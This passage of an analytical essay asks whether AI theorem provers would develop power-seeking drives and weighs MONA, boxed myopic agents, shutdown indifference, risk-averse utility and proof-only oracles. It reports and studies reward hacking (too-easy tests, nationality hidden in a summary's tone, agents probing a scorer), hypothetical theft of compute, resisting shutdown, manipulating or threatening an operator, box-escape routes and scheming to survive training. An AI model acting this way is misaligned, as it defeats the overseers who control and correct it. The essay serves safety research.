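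In one MONA experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better code, even though the researchers scored each step the same way under both methods. A prover that translates a question into Lean before proving it could similarly choose a translation that is easy to prove.

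The approval must not depend on what actually happens next. In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant each loan. The researchers tried having a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and scored the summary by the result. The model then learned to convey the nationality through the summary's tone. If an overseer similarly scored a prover's steps by how often they led to proofs, the prover would again gain 0.15 by getting a larger computer.

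Relying on approval may prevent a system from finding strategies that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in a 2016 match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later called it brilliant. A prover trained with MONA might similarly give up a strange but useful lemma because no mathematician saw its point.

This drawback does not arise for a prover such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes the whole proof before it receives any response. Its episode is a single step, and Lean can check the proof without an overseer's estimate. MONA makes a difference for agents that use tools while they work.

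In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and advised developers to try better monitoring first. A year and a half later, in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents spent many steps trying to learn how the scorer worked. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step plans like this, but it doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as using a bug in Lean to get a false proof accepted.

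### Boxed Myopic AI

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe Boxed Myopic AI, a variant of the ideal agent AIXI that combines short-sighted reward with physical isolation. They present it as an exception to the thesis that a generally intelligent agent will seek power by default.

The agent's computer is in a room with a human operator and has no connection to the outside world. At each step, the agent displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. The room has one door, and no information can leave while it is closed. If somebody presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for each remaining step. The episode also has a time limit.

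The agent chooses its actions to maximize its reward in the current episode only. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode is over. By then, the agent has received all of that episode's reward. Taking over every computer on Earth would add nothing to its score, even if it knew how. Cohen and colleagues argue that it would therefore go on with its task even if it were omniscient.

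A boxed prover working on one of the 100 theorems would have only the compute in the room. With one unit, its chance of finding a proof is 0.40. If it persuades the operator to leave the room to get nine more, the episode ends and that chance falls to zero. But if nine spare units are already in the room, it has as much incentive to use them as any other prover, because boxing removes only the incentive to seek power outside.

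Lean could give the rewards instead of a person. Cohen and colleagues allow for an automatic reward on simple tasks. They say the operator is there to judge work that no program can judge, such as a research proposal, rather than for safety.

The design also requires the agent to believe that outside power is useless, which is harder to ensure because the agent has to learn how the world works from experience. The computer stores each reward in memory, and somebody could change that memory later. In one possible world model, the reward is the number the operator enters, while in another it is the number the memory ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit everything the agent has seen. But an agent that accepted the memory-based model might try to trick the operator into starting a process, once outside the room, that would raise the stored number.

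This possibility is a weakness of the causal-diagram test. A diagram of the room has no path from the agent's actions through the outside world to the rewards of the same episode, but the agent may still act as if there were one if its world model contains such a path. Cohen and colleagues themselves warn that a good diagram does not guarantee good behaviour.

Their solution is to make the agent favour world models that need little memory during an episode. A model can use unlimited memory between episodes, but only a fixed number of memory cells, ℓ, while an episode is under way. Before the agent has seen any evidence, it gives each model a weight that depends on this number:

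weight ∝ β^ℓ

The designers choose a β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, a model that needs ten more memory cells has a starting weight ten billion times smaller. A model in which the outside world can't affect the current rewards can leave the outside world frozen during the episode and update it afterwards. A model that includes such an effect has to track the room and the outside world at the same time, which should take more memory.

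Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate world model in which outside power can affect the current rewards needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model in which it can't. They then prove that, as the designers make β smaller, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will, from some episode onwards, use only world models in which outside power can't affect the current rewards.

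The theorem doesn't show how many episodes this takes, or that the agent is safe before then. Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument about the early period. They expect the agent to learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

In a later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) looked for evidence about the memory assumption. For each of ten simulated control tasks, they found the smallest neural network among programs with above-average results. The networks were 8 to 24 units wide for tasks with two to four variables, and 400 and 1,600 units wide for two walking tasks with 24 variables. This suggests that larger environments take more memory to model, but the assumption requires more than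 that. A better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they had found no such data.

The agent also has a human mentor, who chooses all the actions in some episodes. The agent is more likely to hand over an episode when it expects to learn more from the mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove that these handovers become steadily rarer, and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

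Nobody can run the algorithm as Cohen and colleagues state it. Their proofs require a true model of the world to be among those the agent considers. To ensure this, the agent would have to consider an enormous range of computer programs as world models, including one that simulated the whole world. Cohen and colleagues call the design "wildly intractable", but hope it will guide practical ones, much as the theory of perfect play in games came before AlphaZero.

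Developers could still put a real prover in a sealed room and reward it for one theorem at a time. The reasoning behind the design would still apply, but its proof of safety would not. Isolation would limit a prover less than most systems, since a prover needs little more than Lean and a library of known theorems. But it could not look up new papers during an episode or call on other companies' models as Numina-Lean-Agent does.

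Two of the dangers Cohen and colleagues discuss come from having an operator in the room. The agent has a reason to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. It might also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator could defeat such a threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. If Lean gives the rewards, the room doesn't need an operator, so the prover has nobody there to deceive or threaten.

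Developers might still want a person to judge whether a formal statement matches the original question. To help that person, the 2021 version suggests having two agents in the same room argue for opposite answers. Both would lose if the door opened before the debate ended.

### Indifference to shutdown

Thornley's theorems showed how hard it is to make an agent neutral about shutdown if it can compare every pair of prospects. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses Thornley's proposal to avoid this difficulty by training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent prefers 40 proofs in a week to 30, but has no preference between running for a week and stopping on Wednesday.

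Suppose the agent with 100 theorems might be shut down halfway through the week. If it does nothing to prevent this, it will have 20 proofs after a shutdown or 40 after a full week. If it spends time trying to prevent the shutdown, it will have 18 or 38. That is fewer proofs for either length of time, so it should leave the off switch alone. An ordinary agent might accept the loss of two proofs to improve its chance of a full week.

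This design does not remove the reason to gather compute, because 52 proofs in a week are still better than 40. It may even make theft more likely. The original agent was deterred from taking another user's compute when the chance of being caught was above 23%, because it could be shut down. An agent with no preference between a short run and a long one has no clear reason to be deterred by shutdown.

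Thorstad objects that solutions like this one impose a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in return for safety. For example, a prover whose preferences don't favour a full week over half a week might stop early for no reason. If it did this half the time, it would average 30 proofs instead of 40.

He also suggests that designers could make more use of preferences that depend on requests. For example, his dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but drops it when asked. A prover could similarly prefer to keep working unless its owner asked it to stop. Thornley doubts that developers could be confident that they had trained a strong and general enough dislike of interfering with the off switch. Thorstad thinks that arguments for catastrophic risk have not yet shown the problem to be serious enough to settle whether the tax is worth accepting.

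### Goals with a limit, and resources that lose their value

A prover whose goal has an upper limit can run out of reasons to gather compute. Suppose the agent gets full credit for proving 20 of its 100 theorems and no extra credit for more. With one unit of compute, its chance of reaching 20 is already above 99.99%, so even a tiny risk of losing everything outweighs the benefit of taking nine more units. But the limit may halve the number of proofs the owner gets, since the agent has no reason to continue after the twentieth. The agent also has a reason to avoid shutdown until it reaches its target, because being switched off on the first morning, before it has any proofs, would leave it with no credit.

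Another approach is to make each extra unit of resources worth less to the system than the last. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from a research organization, proposes training AIs to approximate this utility function:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

*w* is the system's wealth in dollars, and α determines how quickly the value of additional wealth declines. Utility can never exceed 1, so controlling the whole universe would give the system only slightly more utility than a modest fortune.

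Forethought's main example is an AI with α = 0.01 that thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and would get nothing if it failed. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it what they promised. Rebellion is worth at most 0.50 to it, while a promised payment of *x* dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), so it prefers the payment once *x* reaches about $394. An AI that valued each dollar equally would demand more than half the universe.

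A similar curve would make the agent with 100 theorems more cautious. If its utility for *n* proofs is 1 − e^(−0.05n), then 40 proofs are worth about 0.86 and 52 about 0.93. It would refuse to take another user's compute if the chance of being noticed was above about 7%, compared with 23% before. It would still take the compute if it was sure it wouldn't be noticed. Forethought similarly accepts that risk aversion won't restrain an AI that is nearly certain to succeed.

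Too much risk aversion creates a different problem, because an AI might then prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394. With risk aversion of α = 0.01 it would choose to earn the money, but with a much higher α it would steal. A prover might similarly take small amounts of idle processor time that nobody is likely to miss.

### The provability oracle

The strictest design comes from Yudkowsky's dialogue between Alice and Bob. Alice starts with an AI that only answers questions and adds restrictions as Bob objects. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, but Bob suggests that the AI might create radio signals by controlling the currents in its transistors. She hides its hardware from it behind three layers of simulation. He replies that it could manipulate the people who read its answers, and that even if nobody told it about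 people, it might deduce a great deal from its own code. She then limits each answer to a few bits and controls when it arrives, since the timing could also carry information.

Bob next questions whether people can trust the answer. A few bits are useful only if the question is important, so Alice proposes asking which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. But people cannot check the reply, and an AI with the wrong goals could choose whichever policy would help a hostile AI come to power later.

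Alice's final version, in which the AI can only send proofs of preset theorems to a checker, avoids this problem. A malicious prover could withhold a proof, but it could not make a sound checker accept a false theorem. People see only the checker's output, a 0 or a 1, so the prover can't use the proof to persuade them.

For the 100 theorems, the owner would receive 100 answers, about 40 of them positive. The prover would have no output that could rent a server or take over another user's account. It might still gain compute indirectly if people responded to its failures by buying a larger computer. A prover that valued later proofs could then have a reason to fail on purpose. Rewarding it for one theorem at a time would remove that reason, so developers would do well to combine the two designs.

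The design has a drawback for mathematicians, who want to understand why a theorem is true. Bob instead complains that the system might work but is useless, because he can't see how knowing whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable would save the world. When Alice says that it could advance mathematics in general, he dismisses this as one more contribution to a big pool. She protests that it could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob replies that if his group had always had such a machine, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but his own would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month.

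Bob counts a system as useful only if it could protect the world from other AIs, a standard that almost no useful invention would meet. Mathematics that was decades ahead would be valuable to physicists, engineers and mathematicians even if it did nothing for his own research. Some of it would also make computers safer. Engineers verifying a program often know in advance that they need to prove it meets its specification, and they may need only reliable confirmation that it does. Cohen and colleagues' design for a sealed room, for example, calls for a formally verified operating system.

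## How could a prover trained that way still acquire the drives?

A prover can earn a separate reward for each theorem and still come to value proofs in general. As with the chess robot trained on matches of 100 games, its rewards may not reveal which goal it has learned. A prover that wants only the current proof and one that wants as many proofs as possible might behave the same until they had a chance to gather compute for next week's proofs.

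### Why a short reward can produce a long goal

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives the example of a model rewarded for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. The model could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, because that goal might also earn high reward over ten minutes. He calls this a beyond-episode goal and points out that evolution seems to have produced something similar, since some people care about what happens a trillion years from now even though evolution has been running for only a few billion.

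Training works against a broad goal when acting on that goal lowers the current reward. A prover that used half the time it had for each theorem to prepare for later ones would find fewer proofs, so training would weaken the habit. But if the prover never has an opportunity to prepare during training, the broad goal doesn't lower its reward, and training doesn't weaken the goal.

Carlsmith suggests that training might favour the broad goal if it is simpler to represent, which would leave more of the network free for the task. For a prover that sees only formal statements, training seems at least as likely to favour the narrow goal. The prover would have to represent later theorems in some way to have the goal of obtaining proofs of them, and that would take up capacity it could use for mathematics. The critic of MIRI's essay made a similar argument about chess programs.

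If a prover acquired the broad goal and understood how its training worked, it might be impossible to tell from its rewards. If the prover neglected the current theorem, training would change it and might replace its goal, so it would have a reason to work hard on every theorem until training ended. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had an example of an AI developing this strategy naturally. The strategy could also only help a broad goal survive training; it doesn't explain how a prover would acquire one.

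### What agents learn to want

Agents often learn something other than what their designers rewarded. In the maze experiments of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), simulated mice earned reward only for reaching cheese, which in many mazes was in a corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, some mice missed it but could still find the corner.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies whether such unintended preferences follow a pattern. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes. Each agent received a reward of 1 for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and a penalty of 0.1 for every other move. Twelve agents learned to find only one object, and the other 96 then learned to find a second.

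The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Its training had not taught it how to choose between them. They tried to describe each agent's choices by giving every object a score *s*:

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would not fit any set of scores. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right for 89.73% of those pairs, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences about situations their training had never covered.

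Agents later trained on a second object also still valued features of the first, even if the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and was slower to value the second object's new features. Developers who turn a general language model into a prover also train it in stages, so preferences from an earlier stage might survive the training on theorems. However, these agents' preferences were about coloured shapes in a maze, and the experiment didn't test whether any of them cared what happened after the episode.

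Even if the proof checker Lean judged every proof correctly, its rewards would not determine what a prover learns to pursue. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), researchers trained language models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always in position A. Every reward was accurate, but the models learned to favour that position rather than the correct answer, and the change carried over to kinds of questions they had not trained on.

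### Does training on checkable answers encourage the drives?

The most direct evidence comes from an October 2026 study of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think. The model learned from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally from rewards for answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave 16 saved versions of the model the same 76 scenarios about behaviours such as evading shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people. Another language model judged whether each response expressed the behaviour its scenario tested.

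| Stage of training | Responses judged to express such behaviour |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of training on checkable answers | 46.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe this as an early rise followed by a fall, but most of the rise came from the comparisons, before the model was rewarded for checkable answers. During the first 450 steps of the last stage, when those rewards were used, the rate stayed between 34% and 41% except for the one reading of 46.1%, which was only six scenarios above the starting rate. The later fall is much clearer. In a larger model from the same family, the rate also fell, from 35.5% after training on example answers to 22.4% in the final version.

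These results count against the idea that rewarding a model for correct mathematics generally makes it more inclined towards the drives. They would also be expected if a short task gives a model little reason to seek power. But the models only wrote about hypothetical situations, and a second judge agreed with the first on just 69% of responses on average. Responses were also limited to 1,024 tokens, so the later versions might have scored lower partly because they reasoned for longer and ran out of space before stating a plan.

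### Choosing which provers to keep

Developers who reward single theorems may still compare whole versions of a prover and keep the best. Suppose a company runs ten versions, each on its own computer. Nine prove 40 theorems each per week. The tenth saves useful lemmas to disk, which takes time, so it proves only 38 in the first week. In the second week the saved lemmas help it prove 50, for a total of 88, compared with 80 for each of the others.

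Training on single theorems discourages the habit of saving lemmas, because saving one takes time and helps only with later theorems. But if the company copies the version with the highest two-week total, it copies the habit as well. The same would happen if the tenth version left a program running to reserve processors for the following week. Giving the most successful versions more compute would increase their lead.

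Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) identified this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* and tested for it with a simple game. In each round, an agent either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in that round and raises it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages -0.5. The researchers trained agents on the current round's reward alone, so a properly myopic agent should defect.

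With ordinary training, the agents defected. Krueger and colleagues then trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. These agents often learned to cooperate, giving up immediate reward for more later. Cooperation was more common in larger groups, which are more likely to include an unusually cooperative agent, and when the researchers copied agents more often.

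Copying could favour cooperation even if the researchers compared the agents on only one round. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it already benefits from that. A company that ranked its provers only on this week's proofs could still favour the one that saved lemmas last week.

Some training methods can produce far-sighted behaviour without copying. In Q-learning, an agent estimates how much reward each action brings and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues set such an agent to ignore future rewards, but in three of five runs it cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. The agent tended to repeat its last action, so it mostly tried cooperating right after a round in which it had also cooperated, and this made cooperation look better than it was. Carlsmith notes that agents trained with policy-gradient methods,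 the family that includes DeepSeek's method for training its prover, learned to defect in the same kind of game.

In the tests with copying, each agent was a single adjustable number that set its chance of defecting. It could not plan or want anything, so its cooperation was a habit, like the distant moves of the tic-tac-toe player. But if a prover can plan, a goal of finding more proofs in the long run could give it many useful habits at once, so selection might favour the goal itself. The maze experiment doesn't test this, because Brown and Young did not copy the most successful agents.

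Selection rewards foresight only if something carries over from one theorem to the next. In the simple tests, Krueger and colleagues greatly reduced the effect by moving agents between copies of the environment, so another agent received the benefits of cooperating. Some small groups still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method failed in a more complicated simulation of a news service, where copying the most accurate recommenders had led to larger changes in users' interests.

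A company could do the same for provers by moving them between computers, or it could wipe each computer after every theorem. It could also compare versions on a fixed set of problems with a fixed amount of compute. The tenth version would then gain nothing from its saved lemmas, and the time it spent saving them would put it behind the others.

### Training on mathematics alone

Withholding information about the world addresses a different part of the problem. Even a prover that wanted as many proofs as possible would not guard its plug if it didn't know it had one, and formal mathematics alone would give it very little evidence that the plug exists.

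A prover trained that way might still get some information about the outside world. Lean runs on a physical computer, and developers often limit how long it can spend on a tactic. If a slow tactic succeeds at night but fails in the afternoon, when other people are using the computer, the failures are evidence of the computer's workload. The developers also inspect the system, fix its faults and decide what to train it on next, so their actions could reveal something about them. People who distrust this kind of isolation also say that nobody knows how to keep computers secure even against human attackers.

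A prover with no goal beyond the current theorem would have little use for most of this knowledge. Training would reinforce knowledge of which tactics tend to run out of time, because it helps the prover choose better ones, but knowing that the owner plans to replace the computer next month would not help with the current theorem. A prover could use information about hardware to pursue a goal, but the information would not give it that goal.

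A prover built from a general language model loses most of this protection, and what the model has read about AI also affects how it expects an AI to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models from scratch on the same kinds of text, varying how much of it was about AI. They asked each model to choose between an acceptable and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The misaligned action was often something that helps with many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources.

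The model that read ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When the researchers removed most discussion of AI, the figure fell to 31%. When they kept that discussion and added artificial documents about AIs behaving well, which made up about 1% of the text, it fell to 9%. Each question had only two options, so guessing would produce about 50%, and the 45% is weak evidence that the model favoured the misaligned actions. The lower figures are more informative, and they show that adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI, at least in what the models said they would do.

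The differences partly persisted after the models were later trained to be safe and helpful assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good examples. Tice and colleagues did not then train the models to prove theorems, so their results do not show how much of the difference would remain after that.

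Mathematical training can also change how a language model behaves outside mathematics. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, trained eight models on ordinary school mathematics problems with worked solutions. The share of harmful requests they complied with rose by about 5 percentage points on average, with individual results ranging from a slight fall to a rise of 14 points. When the researchers gave models similar texts but asked them only to copy information, the share hardly changed. Complying with harmful requests isn't one of the basic drives, but developers can't assume that mathematical training leaves a model's other behaviour unchanged.

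As a compromise, developers could train a prover on mathematics and computer programs but no ordinary text. They would have to remove comments and informative names from the programs, since these contain many clues about people and machines. The resulting prover could not discuss a proof with a mathematician or plan one in ordinary language as DeepSeek's model does.

Carlsmith thinks developers should explore ways to keep AI systems from understanding their own situation, and that tasks such as coding may not require it. But he would not rely on this, because an assistant with internet access and live information about its users will easily learn where it is and who it works for.

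### Is every restriction a problem to solve?

Omohundro said in his Memphis talk that trying to stop capable systems from improving themselves was hopeless. If designers kept a system from reaching its own code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they instead made it feel revulsion at changing its code, it might build other agents to run the improved version, or add a layer of software on top of its code and change only that layer.

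But he limited the claim about barriers to a system for which changing itself is "actually in the service of its goals". A locked door to the server room is an obstacle to a prover whose goal is to produce more proofs next month, but not to one whose only goal is to prove a theorem it will finish today. The claim describes what a system with a far-reaching goal would do, so it can't be the reason to expect that a prover will develop such a goal.

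Thorstad makes a similar criticism of arguments that AI systems will resist shutdown with catastrophic results. He accepts that the instrumental convergence thesis is the standard starting point for these arguments. But he argues that even if agents are likely to preserve themselves, showing that they would cause a catastrophe to do so takes much stronger premises, which need their own support.

Even a prover with a short-term goal may still try to remove some restrictions. A limit of 512 search steps can prevent it from finishing the current proof, which would give a capable prover a reason to change the limit if it could. The agents that attacked Hugging Face similarly treated the scorer as an obstacle to a passing score.

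Restrictions that are part of a system's goal work differently. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini stopped working on their mathematics problems when their instructions made it clear that allowing a shutdown took priority. Omohundro's example of revulsion falls between these cases. A system that dislikes only the act of editing its own code can have another agent make the change. Designers would have to make the system dislike the improvement itself, so that another agent's help would get it nothing it wants.

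### How ordinary improvements undo the design

Mathematicians will want provers that can handle longer projects. When each of the 100 theorems was a separate episode, the prover had too little time to get nine extra units of compute. If its developers instead rewarded it for completing a two-week project, getting that compute would take only about 2.5% of the episode. If it were shut down on the second day, it would also lose the reward for the whole project.

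Rewarding a prover over shorter periods would not necessarily prevent it from acquiring a long-term goal if the rewards depended on judgements about long-term effects. Carlsmith describes a company that rewards a model immediately for actions that seem likely to raise its profits over many years. If the company judges those actions well enough, the model that gets the most reward might be one that cares about long-term profit. Similarly, an overseer who approved each of a prover's steps according to its value for a ten-year research programme could teach the prover to care about the programme. MONA keeps later results from affecting the reward, but it can't guarantee that the prover's goal will be equally short-term.

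A prover that chooses its own problems could earn its reward with trivial ones. The obvious remedy is to give more credit for theorems that turn out to be useful in later work. But the prover's reward would then depend on what happened after it finished the proof, including whether anyone kept it running to do the later work.

Memory that lasts from one theorem to the next would save a prover from rediscovering the same lemmas. It would also restore the advantage the tenth version had before the company wiped its computers, and it would let a prover collect clues about its situation that were too weak to be useful in a single episode. For example, a prover that recorded when its tactics timed out could learn after a few weeks that the computer was faster at night.

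Tools would give a prover ways to act on what it had learned. If an agent like Numina-Lean-Agent could schedule its own jobs, it might put off a hard theorem until the computer was idle, which most owners would welcome. But it could also use the same tool to reserve the computer for the next month.
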